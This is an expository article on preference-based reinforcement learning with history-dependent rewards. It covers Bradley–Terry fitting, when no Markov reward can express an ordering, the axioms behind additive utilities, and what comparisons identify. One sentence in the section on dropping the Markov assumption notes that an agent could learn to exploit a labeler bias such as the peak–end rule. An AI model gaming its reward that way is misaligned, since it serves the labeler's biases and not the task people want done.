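# Reward models that depend on history: what trajectory comparisons can identify, and how many they need

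## What does it mean to fit a reward to comparisons, and to let it depend on history?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's choices between examples of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number for each step the agent takes, and the agent learns to maximise the total. Writing a reward by hand is hard for a task like cleaning a table, where most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one but could not express the difference as a formula over sensor readings. Instead, a person, called the labeler, picks the better of two attempts. A program then searches for a reward that accounts for many such picks, and the agent trains on that reward.

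The usual reward model scores each step from the current situation and action alone, then adds up the scores. Some preferences do not fit this form, because the worth of a step depends on what came before it. A reward that depends on history can fit them, but there is much more to learn from the same one-word answers to comparisons.

### Trajectories and queries

At each step the agent is in a state *s*, which describes its situation, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves it to a new state, possibly at random. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. An episode lasts *H* steps, and its trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions. With *S* states and *A* actions, there are up to (*SA*)^*H* trajectories.

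A query is a pair of trajectories shown to a labeler, who picks the better one. Often the labeler sees only a segment (a contiguous piece) of each, because whole episodes take too long to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), paid contractors compared segments shown as video clips of one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds on average to answer each query.

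### From choices to a reward

The standard model starts from a utility *u*(τ), a single number for a whole trajectory, with no assumption yet about how it arises from the steps. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, write the probability that the labeler prefers τ to τ′ as

P(τ ≻ τ′) = g( u(τ) − u(τ′) ).

The link function *g* turns a difference in utility into a probability. It never decreases, and it satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1, so swapping the two options swaps the probabilities. If *g* jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, the labeler always picks the option with the higher utility and tosses a coin over ties. If *g* is the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the result is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

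P(τ ≻ τ′) = exp u(τ) / ( exp u(τ) + exp u(τ′) ).

A utility difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable. Let *r* be a candidate reward and *u* the utility that comes from adding up *r* along a trajectory. Over a segment the same sum is called the partial return, and it takes the place of *u*. For query *i*, let Δᵢ be the difference in *u* between the first option and the second, and let yᵢ be 1 if the labeler chose the first and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the data is

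log L(r) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(Δᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(Δᵢ)) ].

Maximum likelihood picks the *r* with the highest likelihood, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. The slope of each term with respect to Δᵢ is yᵢ − σ(Δᵢ), the gap between the answer and its predicted probability. Each update raises the rewards along the chosen trajectory and lowers them along the rejected one, with larger changes when the model gave the answer a lower probability. If the reward depends only on state and action, any step the two trajectories share cancels out.

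If a labeler answers the same query 100 times and chooses the first option 80 times, the best-fitting difference in utility is log(80/20), about 1.39. If the labeler chose the first option every time, there would be no best fit, because the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew. Practical methods limit the size of the estimates. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the parameters. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large parameters, and they assumed that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better.

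The formula depends only on differences in utility. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's utility therefore changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can reveal that constant. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that this ambiguity is harmless, because the constant does not affect which policy is best.

Fitting a utility assumes that one exists. A utility gives each trajectory a single number, which ranks all trajectories from worst to best, but a person may find some pairs impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark such pairs as incomparable and left them out of the data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) keeps them by giving each trajectory several numbers and counting one trajectory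 as better than another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Most work on fitted rewards uses a single number.

### Four kinds of reward

The Bradley–Terry formula is silent about where the utility comes from, and models differ in what they allow.

A stationary Markov reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, though some authors also let it depend on the next state. A stage-dependent Markov reward r(h, s, a) can also depend on the time step *h*, so the same action in the same state can be worth more late in the episode than early. In both cases, a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards.

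A reward with a finite memory state has the form r(m, s, a), where the memory *m* summarizes the history and takes one of *M* values. The memory starts at a fixed value, and after each step a rule δ updates it to δ(m, s, a). A reward machine has this form. It is a finite automaton whose state is the memory and whose transitions output the reward.

An arbitrary utility drops the steps altogether and attaches any number to any trajectory.

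| Kind of reward | Reward for one step | Numbers to learn | With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary Markov | r(s, a) | *SA* | 40 |
| Stage-dependent Markov | r(h, s, a) | *SAH* | 800 |
| Finite memory | r(m, s, a) | *SAM*, and the update rule | 80 if *M* = 2, and one of 2^80 rules |
| Arbitrary utility | none | up to (*SA*)^*H* | about 10^32 |

Each kind contains the one before it, provided the memory is large enough. A stationary reward is a stage-dependent reward that is the same at every step. A reward with a memory that counts steps can reproduce any stage-dependent reward, but the memory needs *H* values, so a two-valued memory is too small to count twenty steps. If the memory can hold the entire history, the reward can reproduce every utility by being zero until the last step, where it equals u(τ). An arbitrary utility and an unrestricted history-dependent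 reward, one that may depend at each step on everything before it, can therefore express the same preferences.

A reward model can depend on history without learning a separate value for every trajectory. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the utility is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the whole trajectory. Only *d* weights have to be learned, even though the features need not split into contributions from single steps. This approach requires knowing the right features beforehand.

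### A key, a door and one bit of memory

Suppose a person is in a building with a hall, an office where a key hangs, and a locked door. An episode has four steps, and the state is only the person's location. Picking up the key or turning the door handle brings the person back to the hall. In one trajectory, the person goes to the office, picks up the key, goes to the door and turns the handle. In another, the person goes to the door, turns the handle, goes to the office and picks up the key. Both trajectories contain the same four state-action pairs in a different order, so every stationary Markov reward gives them the same total, although only the first opens the door. A bonus for turning the handle at the fourth step would separate them, but it would give the same bonus to someone who waited in the hall for two steps and then turned the handle without the key.

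One bit of memory solves the problem. Let *m* be 0 at the start and 1 once the person has picked up the key. Turning the handle earns 1 if *m* is 1 and nothing otherwise. If we redefine the state as the pair (*s*, *m*), "at the door with the key" and "at the door without it" become different states. The reward is then Markov again, because it depends only on the new state and the action. The transitions are Markov too, because the next *m* depends only on the current *m*, *s* and action. The number of states doubles from three to six, and every standard reinforcement learning method applies as before.

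Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on how the state is described as much as on the task. The agent also needs access to the memory, because the right move from the hall depends on whether the person already holds the key. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a simulated version in which the state is a position on a plane and a treasure zone gives no reward until the agent has visited a key zone. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on numerical scores for whole trajectories instead of pairwise choices. While the agent was training, the network supplied both its reward and the memory, which the agent received along with the state.

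In this example, it was obvious what to remember. Usually it isn't, and the safe choice is to remember everything. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already does this for language models. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) describes a person judging a model's output, where the action is the next token (a word or piece of one) and the state is the text so far. A Markov reward on that state can depend on every earlier word, so requiring the reward to be Markov doesn't limit what it can express. The difficulty is the number of possible texts, almost none of which a labeler will see twice.

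### The two-step example

A much smaller case is enough for most of the theory. It has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. An episode has two steps, so the four trajectories are *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. The labeler prefers trajectories that change action to those that do not, so *ab* and *ba* each beat *aa* and *bb*. For example, someone choosing between pasta and rice on two evenings might want variety but not mind which comes first.

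With only one state, any structure comes from the preferences, and the state can be left out of the notation. A stationary Markov reward gives *ab* the utility r(a) + r(b), and a stage-dependent one gives it r(1, a) + r(2, b). No values of r in either form produce the labeler's ordering. Adding a memory of the previous action makes that ordering possible. Let the reward be 1 at the second step if the action differs from the remembered one, and 0 in every other case. The utilities are then 1 for *ab* and *ba* and 0 for *aa* and *bb*, and under the Bradley–Terry model the labeler picks a changing trajectory over a repeating one about 73% of the time. This reward also implies that the labeler is indifferent between *ab* and *ba*, and between *aa* and *bb*, which the stated preferences leave open.

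### Where the Markov assumption came from, and why researchers dropped it

Learning from comparisons of behaviour is older than deep learning, but the form now in general use comes from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with small problems or hand-made features, and some had asked people about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to people's choices between short clips and used it to train agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Their network scored one observation and one action at a time, except on Atari, where it took in the last four observations. In a footnote, they also suggested giving the reward memory, with a recurrent network over the whole sequence, for environments that the agent sees only in part.

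Most later work kept the step-by-step form, often without comment. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward model whose input is a single transition assumes that a Markov reward can express the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this assumption can be false, because there are orderings of trajectories that no Markov reward can express.

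The other reasons for giving up the assumption concern the labeler. A person watches a clip from beginning to end, and earlier events can affect how they judge later ones. Early and colleagues mention the peak–end rule (the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending) and anchoring (the influence of a first impression). Kausik and colleagues cite neuroscience research on internal states, which are hidden variables that shape how people perceive and respond. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) suspected that the Markov assumption was one reason preference learning needed so much human feedback. In their model, the reward at each step depends on the segment up to that point, and a weight that depends on the whole segment sets how much the step counts. If all weights equal 1 and the reward ignores the past, the model reduces to the standard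 one. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton ranks the segments instead of a person, and the agent uses those rankings to learn a reward for a task with a required order of events.

Early and colleagues interpret the hidden memory in two ways. It may stand for a fact about the world that the labeler can see but the state description leaves out, like the key, in which case the agent should act on it. Or it may stand for something in the labeler's mind, such as a mood or a bias in adding up impressions. An agent that learns to exploit a bias like the peak–end rule has not learned the task any better. Comparisons alone are not enough to determine which of the two a fitted memory represents.

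Tractability was also a good reason to keep the Markov form. Abel and colleagues doubted that general history-based rewards were a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Drago and colleagues restrict their 2026 analysis to Markov rewards for the same reason, since a learner would have to include every trajectory in at least one query to recover an arbitrary utility. Their 2025 paper describes the steps from raw preferences to a utility, and from a utility to a Markov reward, as giving up expressive power for tractability.

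Letting the reward depend on history reverses the second of those steps and raises three questions. What can an unlimited number of comparisons determine about such a reward? How many comparisons are needed to learn the reward, or to learn a policy that scores well under it? When a fitted model depends on the past, does that dependence come from the labelers' judgements or from the fitting?

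## Which trajectory orderings can no Markov reward express?

One line of algebra on four trajectories proves that some orderings fit no Markov reward. The same algebra gives a test for whether a given list of comparisons fits one.

### The two-step case

In the example with one state, two actions and two steps, the labeler prefers the changing trajectories *ab* and *ba* to the repeating ones, *aa* and *bb*. Under a stage-dependent reward, the utilities are

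u(ab) = r(1, a) + r(2, b)
u(ba) = r(1, b) + r(2, a)
u(aa) = r(1, a) + r(2, a)
u(bb) = r(1, b) + r(2, b).

The first two lines contain the same four rewards as the last two, so

u(ab) + u(ba) = u(aa) + u(bb).

Under any stage-dependent reward, the returns of *ab* and *ba* add up to the same total as the returns of *aa* and *bb*, because each pair has one *a* and one *b* at each stage. No such reward can rank *ab* and *ba* each above both *aa* and *bb*, since the first total would then be larger. The same holds for stationary rewards, which are a special case, and for discounted rewards, because multiplying the second reward by a discount factor gives another stage-dependent reward.

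Two of the labeler's preferences are enough to rule out a Markov reward. Preferring *ab* to *aa* requires r(2, b) > r(2, a), but preferring *ba* to *bb* requires r(2, b) < r(2, a). To satisfy both, the reward for the second action would have to depend on the first.

A utility is additive if it is a sum of stage-dependent Markov rewards. The interaction contrast u(ab) + u(ba) − u(aa) − u(bb) measures how much the value of the second action depends on the first, and it is zero for every additive utility. If the changing trajectories ab and ba have utility 1 and the repeating trajectories aa and bb have utility 0, the contrast is 2.

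There are 24 ways to rank four trajectories without ties, and additive utilities produce only eight of them. Let x = r(1, a) − r(1, b) and y = r(2, a) − r(2, b). Up to a constant, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* have utilities x + y, x, y and 0. The ranking depends only on the signs of x and y and on which has the larger absolute value, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 cases. In all eight, the best and worst trajectories differ at both steps. With three steps, there are eight combinations of signs and six orders of absolute value, and the largest absolute value either exceeds the sum of the other two or doesn't. That gives 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 rankings out of 40,320, or one in 420. People don't rank trajectories at random, so these fractions don't estimate how often human preferences fail to be additive.

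### Three kinds of task and a linear program

Abel and colleagues used essentially the same four trajectories in their impossibility proof. In their version, the agent acts first in one state and then in another. Because the state shows which step the agent is on, even a stationary reward can differ between steps, just as a stage-dependent one can. It still cannot rank the changing trajectories above the repeating ones.

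Their theorem covers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses a policy task if its expected discounted total from the start state separates or orders the policies as required. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid world where the state is the agent's position. Four policies do this, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others. Some failures are trivial, because no reward can make one policy better than another if the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

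Abel and colleagues also showed how to decide whether a suitable reward exists. For trajectories, each preference is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, because a trajectory's total reward is a sum. A linear program finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin ε, with the size of the rewards limited so that scaling them up cannot increase the margin. A reward that expresses the ordering exists only if this margin is positive, in which case the program returns one. The running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons, although a complete ordering of all trajectories may be exponentially long. The method relies on rewards being free to take any value. For policy orderings, deciding whether a reward limited to the values 0 and 1 can express the ordering is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

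To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and ran the program on each set. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. More sets were expressible when acceptable policies only had to beat every unacceptable one than when they all had to be exactly optimal. Fewer were expressible as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results suggest that failures are not confined to contrived cases, at least for random tasks. However, the experiment did not include trajectory orderings, and Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to their environments.

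### Matching counts

The two-step argument works because the preferred trajectories and the rejected ones contain the same pieces. Whenever no Markov reward can express an ordering, this is the reason.

For a trajectory τ, let φ(τ) be a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each combination of step, state and action. The entry is 1 if the trajectory takes that action in that state at that step. An additive utility is then u(τ) = r · φ(τ), the sum of the rewards whose entries are 1. Suppose the labeler strictly prefers τᵢ to τᵢ′ for i = 1, …, n. No stage-dependent reward satisfies all *n* preferences exactly when some collection of them, with repeats allowed, has matching totals:

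Σ φ(τᵢ) = Σ φ(τᵢ′).

One direction is immediate. If the totals match, every additive utility gives the preferred trajectories the same total utility as the rejected ones, so none can give each preferred trajectory more utility than the one it was preferred to.

For the other direction, let dᵢ = φ(τᵢ) − φ(τᵢ′), and suppose that no collection has matching totals. Then no weighted average of the dᵢ is zero. (If one were, some whole-number weights would also give a sum of zero, because the dᵢ contain only whole numbers, and repeating each preference that many times would give matching totals.) Let *r* be the weighted average closest to zero. Then r · dᵢ ≥ r · r > 0 for every i, since otherwise moving slightly from *r* towards dᵢ would give a weighted average closer to zero. So *r* is a reward that satisfies every preference.

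This is a form of Farkas' lemma, a standard result on when linear inequalities have a solution. In measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent comparisons, the condition is called finite cancellation, and Dana Scott gave a general version in 1964. When the linear program finds no positive margin, its dual solution gives the weights, so nobody has to search for the collection by hand. Real labelers make mistakes, so a single matching collection in their comparisons is weak evidence against a Markov reward.

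A single comparison can rule out every stationary reward, because the counts ignore the order of steps. One example is a comparison between fetching the key before trying the door and doing the same things in the opposite order. No single comparison can rule out every stage-dependent reward, because two different trajectories must differ at some step, and the rewards at that step can be chosen to fit the comparison.

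Two comparisons are enough to rule out a Markov reward in the key-and-door example. Suppose someone who has just fetched the key would rather try the door than wait in the hall, while someone who has spent two steps waiting would rather keep waiting than walk to a locked door. The preferred trajectories are "fetch, then try" and "wait, then wait", and the rejected ones are "fetch, then wait" and "wait, then try". The preferred and rejected pairs have the same counts at every step. Indifference in the second case would also be enough, because a tie can count in either direction as long as the collection contains at least one strict preference.

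The same construction applies whenever two trajectories pass through the same state at the same step, because swapping what follows leaves their combined reward unchanged. Some failures appear only with three or more comparisons. Suppose someone choosing dinners for two evenings prefers pasta then rice over rice then pasta, rice then soup over soup then rice, and soup then pasta over pasta then soup. All six menus are different, so the preferences contain no cycle. A stage-dependent reward can satisfy any two of these preferences, but not all three. With an additive utility, the first preference means that eating a dish on the first evening rather than the second adds more for pasta than for rice. The second means that it adds more for rice than for soup, and the third that it adds more for soup than for pasta, which contradicts the first two.

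### Axioms that guarantee a Markov reward

Another way to see what the Markov form assumes is to ask which rules a person's preferences must obey for such a reward to exist. The usual rules concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms require that:

- the person can compare any two lotteries;
- the preferences are transitive;
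- mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better;
- if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that obey all four have a utility, and the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility.

These axioms allow the reward to depend on the entire history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward for a step *t* after a history *h* can be the increase in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is *h* followed by *t*.

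*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) adds an axiom of memorylessness. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, they still prefer A to B after putting the same step in front of both. The labeler who likes change violates this, because *b* is better than *a* after an *a* and worse after a *b*. Under memorylessness, two numbers per step determine the utility, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows:

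u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ).

This form is more general than a sum of rewards. Let r(a) = 1, r(b) = −1, m(a) = 3 and m(b) = 0.5. Then *aa* has utility 4, *ba* has −0.5, *bb* has −1.5 and *ab* has −2. Although these preferences are memoryless, no additive utility gives this ranking, because the best and worst trajectories share their first action.

A plain sum needs a stronger axiom. In Bowling and colleagues' version, someone faces an equal chance of two histories and must add an extra step to the start of one. A plain sum requires that they not care which history gets the step. More generally, the axiom includes a discount for each step, and Bowling and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount can be any non-negative number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) instead drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's fourth axiom. Rewards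 then become lists of numbers, compared by the first entry, with later entries used only to break ties. This suits someone who would refuse any chance of a disaster, however small, whatever else they stood to gain.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, describe the same boundary in terms of frequencies. Let a feature be whatever summary of the history the reward may use. A reward on features and actions exists exactly when preferences between lotteries depend only on how often each feature-action pair occurs, with fixed weights for different times, and the resulting preferences over frequencies obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In the two-step example, an even chance of *ab* or *ba* gives the same frequencies at each step as an even chance of *aa* or *bb*. A Markov reward therefore requires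 indifference between the two lotteries, but the labeler who likes change prefers the first.

Preferences can also have an optimal policy even when no reward expresses them. Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the preferences rank all lotteries over attainable trajectories and a weak preference between two lotteries still holds after both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Ranking policies by one criterion and breaking ties with another meets these conditions, but in general no single reward expresses that ranking, even one that depends on the whole history.

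The axioms concern lotteries over trajectories, so they are hard to check against ordinary preference data, in which labelers compare the trajectories themselves. The counting criterion needs only these comparisons.

### Enlarging the state

The standard reply to all these examples is that the state was too small, as it was in the key and door example. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolves the two-action counterexample by using a larger state.

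Any utility *u* can be expressed with a Markov reward if the state records the history *h*, because the reward can then be the increase u(h·t) − u(h). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction, in which the increases add up to the utility of the whole trajectory.

The argument assumes that the state distinguishes all beginnings of trajectories, or at least those whose differences matter to the labeler, and that the reward model and the agent can both access this state. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that needs the complete history. Abel and colleagues answer the objection by treating the environment and its states as given and asking what a designer can express within them.

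Including the whole history in the state also means that the Markov assumption no longer rules out any consistent ordering. Each trajectory then ends in a state that no other trajectory reaches, so the state counts of the preferred and rejected trajectories match only if the two collections contain exactly the same trajectories. That can happen only if the preferences form a cycle. The number of rewards to learn grows with the number of possible histories.

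Colaço Carr and colleagues give sufficient conditions under which an optimal policy can use only a summary of the history. The first is that preferences depend only on the summary and action frequencies and satisfy the mixing condition. The second is that histories of the same length with the same summary give the same probabilities for the next observation, and lead to the same next summary after the same action and observation.

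Finite memory also has limits when episodes never end. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by which policy orderings each can express over infinite trajectories. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always", can each express tasks that the other cannot.

### How much a Markov approximation loses

A Markov reward that gets some of the ordering wrong can still rank the best trajectory first. In the two-step example, a reward of 1 for *a* at the first step and 1 for *b* at the second makes *ab* the best. But Subramani and colleagues argue that the rest of the ordering matters too, because training often stops short of the optimum and the reward must still distinguish better policies from worse ones.

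In their 2025 paper, Drago and colleagues measure the error with a quadratic program. Let *B* be the matrix whose rows are the counts φ(τ), one row per trajectory, so that *Br* lists the utilities that a reward *r* produces. A ranking leaves the exact utilities open, and the program chooses both the utilities and the reward:

η* = min ‖u − Br‖², over all u and r.

The constraints require *u* to follow the ranking, give neighbouring trajectories utilities at least ε apart, and assign 1 to the best trajectory and 0 to the worst. If a Markov reward can produce the ranking with those gaps, η* is zero.

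For a fixed *u*, finding *r* is an ordinary least-squares problem. With two or more steps, the columns of *B* are dependent, because every trajectory has exactly one state-action pair at each step and so the columns for any one step add up to a column of ones. Adding a constant to all rewards at one step and subtracting it from all rewards at another therefore changes no utility. This means BᵀB has no inverse, although Drago and colleagues use one in their solution and state that including all trajectories makes the columns independent. The pseudo-inverse B⁺ can be used instead, and it gives the smallest of the equally good rewards, r = B⁺u. The error is then (I − BB⁺)u, and the rest of the analysis is unaffected.

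Drago and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the Markov approximation loses at most 2√η* in expected utility. Replacing *u* with *Br* changes any policy's expected utility by at most the largest error on a single trajectory. This can lower the best policy's expected utility and raise another's, so the loss is at most twice the largest error. Finally, they bound the largest error by √η*, the square root of the sum of all squared errors.

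Now take the ranking *ab*, *ba*, *aa*, *bb*, from best to worst. The utilities are 1, p, q and 0, and the additive utilities are those for which the interaction contrast is zero. The squared distance from the nearest one is the squared contrast divided by four, (1 + p − q)²/4. The ranking requires p − q ≥ ε, so the minimum is

η* = (1 + ε)²/4,

and the bound is 2√η* = 1 + ε. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 anyway, and the bound rules nothing out.

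The actual loss depends on a choice that the program leaves open. Only the difference between p and q affects the error, so many pairs are equally good. Two of them, for ε = 0.1, are:

| Trajectory | Utility, q = 0.1 | Markov approximation | Utility, q = 0.5 | Markov approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 1 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| *ba* | 0.2 | −0.075 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| *aa* | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
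| *bb* | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

With q = 0.1, an agent that can choose any of the four trajectories picks *ab* and loses nothing, although the approximation ranks the second-best trajectory last. With q = 0.5, it picks *aa* and loses 0.5. The loss can be as high as 0.55, when q = 0.45 and *aa* ties with *ab* under the approximation. The error on each trajectory is then 0.275, half the loss. So in this example, the last step of the bound makes it too large by a factor of two.

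That step gives a looser bound in longer problems. If each of *N* trajectories has an error of size δ, the bound is 2δ√N. With two actions and twenty steps, there are about a million trajectories, so the bound is below 1 only if δ is below about 0.0005.

The bound also applies only to the utilities that the program picked, which are the ones most favourable to a Markov reward. The labeler's own utilities may be further from additive. If both changing trajectories are worth 1 and both repeating ones 0, the closest additive utility is 0.5 for all four, so it contains no information about what the labeler wants.

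The loss is unavoidable when the best behaviour depends on the past. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. It aims for a high average total but is penalised for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so the total is always 1. No Markov reward on the original state has this policy as its only optimum, because every such reward also has an optimal policy that ignores the past.

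## What do unlimited comparisons settle when reward may depend on the whole history?

Even if labelers answer every permitted query an unlimited number of times, some rewards will predict exactly the same answers, and no further data of the same kind can separate them. Such rewards form an equivalence class. The size of this class depends on whether the answers are noisy and on whether the goal is to identify the utility of whole trajectories or the reward for each step.

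### Noisy answers

If a labeler's answers vary, repeating a query reveals the probability P(τ ≻ τ′). When the link function *g* is known and strictly increasing, that probability gives the difference in utility:

u(τ) − u(τ′) = g⁻¹( P(τ ≻ τ′) ).

For the Bradley–Terry model, g⁻¹(P) is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)).

The queries define a graph with a point for each trajectory and a line between any two that appear in a query together. Reward differences add up along a path, so the answers determine the difference between any two trajectories that a path connects. Each connected part of the graph has one free additive constant, because no query compares its trajectories with those in another part.

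Suppose the labeler who prefers *ab* and *ba* to *aa* and *bb* is never asked about *bb*. The answers show that *ab* and *ba* are each worth 1 more than *aa*, but the utility of *bb* could be anything. A Markov reward fitted to these answers would make *bb* worth 2 more than *aa*, because its interaction contrast must be zero. An agent trained on that reward would choose *bb*, which this labeler likes no better than *aa*.

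In RLHF, labelers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons determine utility only up to a separate constant for each prompt. These constants don't matter for a language model that has to answer whatever prompt it receives. But they mean that the fitted utility can't be used to tell whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another prompt.

Noisy answers also let us check whether a utility exists, because the utility differences they imply must add up to zero around any closed loop of queries. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example with three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two-thirds of comparisons. Each implied difference is log 2, so the three add up to 3 log 2 instead of zero. This can happen when the data combine labelers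 with different tastes, even if each labeler has a utility. The same paper splits a reward model's avoidable loss into a part from treating different responses as the same and a part from such cycles. A reward that depends on the whole history can distinguish every trajectory, which removes only the first part.

All of this requires knowing the link function *g*. If the labeler's noise level is unknown, doubling every utility and making *g* half as steep gives the same probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the scale of the utilities either. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. They study learning from demonstrations, but the same concern applies to comparisons.

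Letting labelers call two trajectories incomparable does not remove the ambiguity either. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives each trajectory one utility per objective, such as speed and safety. The more the objectives disagree about a pair, the more likely the labeler is to call it incomparable. If the utilities are linear in known features and the queries are sufficiently varied, the answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers do not determine which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can produce the same answers.

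### Noiseless answers

A labeler who never makes mistakes reveals only which of two trajectories is better. Any strictly increasing transformation of *u* predicts the same answers, so even complete data determine only the order of the trajectories.

That may not be enough to choose a policy. Drago and colleagues (2025) give an example with three trajectories. Policy A produces the best one 50% of the time and the middle one 50% of the time. Policy B produces the best one 80% of the time and the worst one 20%.

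| Utilities (best, middle, worst) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 |

Both sets of utilities rank the trajectories in the same order, but policy B is better under the first set and policy A is better under the second. With noisy answers, a Bradley–Terry labeler would choose the middle trajectory over the worst about 88% of the time under the first set and 98% under the second, so the choice frequencies are enough to distinguish the two sets.

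Drago and colleagues also prove when the order is enough to compare two policies. One policy is at least as good as another under every utility with the given order exactly when, for every *n*, it is at least as likely to produce one of the *n* best trajectories. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Here, policy B is more likely to produce the best trajectory, but policy A is more likely to produce one of the best two, so neither dominates. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the order is always enough to find an optimal policy, because the agent can produce the best attainable trajectory every time.

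A labeler who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that under Bradley–Terry noise, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two utilities are. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a labeler chose the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the difference in utility, the answers would determine only the order of the options, as they would if the labeler made no mistakes.

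Questions about lotteries can recover the missing information without noise. In the example, policy A is better exactly when the middle trajectory is worth more than a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, so asking the labeler to choose between those two options shows whether A is better. If a labeler answers all such questions according to expected utility, the answers determine the utility up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

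### Dividing a utility among steps

A history-dependent reward divides a trajectory's utility among its steps, and comparisons of full trajectories provide no information about how to do this.

Let p_t be the first *t* steps of a trajectory, including the state and action at step *t*. Then p_0 is the empty prefix, p_H is the full trajectory, and the utility is the sum of the rewards r(p_1), …, r(p_H). Take any function Φ of prefixes that is zero for full trajectories, and let

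r′(p_t) = r(p_t) + Φ(p_t) − Φ(p_{t−1}).

The new reward adds Φ(p_t) at step *t* and subtracts it at step *t* + 1. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ(p_0), which is the same for every trajectory. So *r* and r′ predict the same answers to every query.

If the graph of queries is connected and the answers are noisy, this is the only ambiguity. Suppose that r′ gives every trajectory a utility *c* higher than *r* does. Let Φ(p_t) be the total of r′ − r over the first *t* steps, minus *c*. Then Φ is zero for full trajectories and increases by r′ − r at each step. If the answers are noiseless, any strictly increasing transformation of the utility also fits them.

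The two-step example has six history-dependent rewards, one for each non-empty prefix. Two ways of choosing them are:

| Prefix | Paid at the end | With an advance for *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 10 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |
| *aa* | 0 | −10 |
| *ab* | 1 | −9 |
| *ba* | 1 | 1 |
| *bb* | 0 | 0 |

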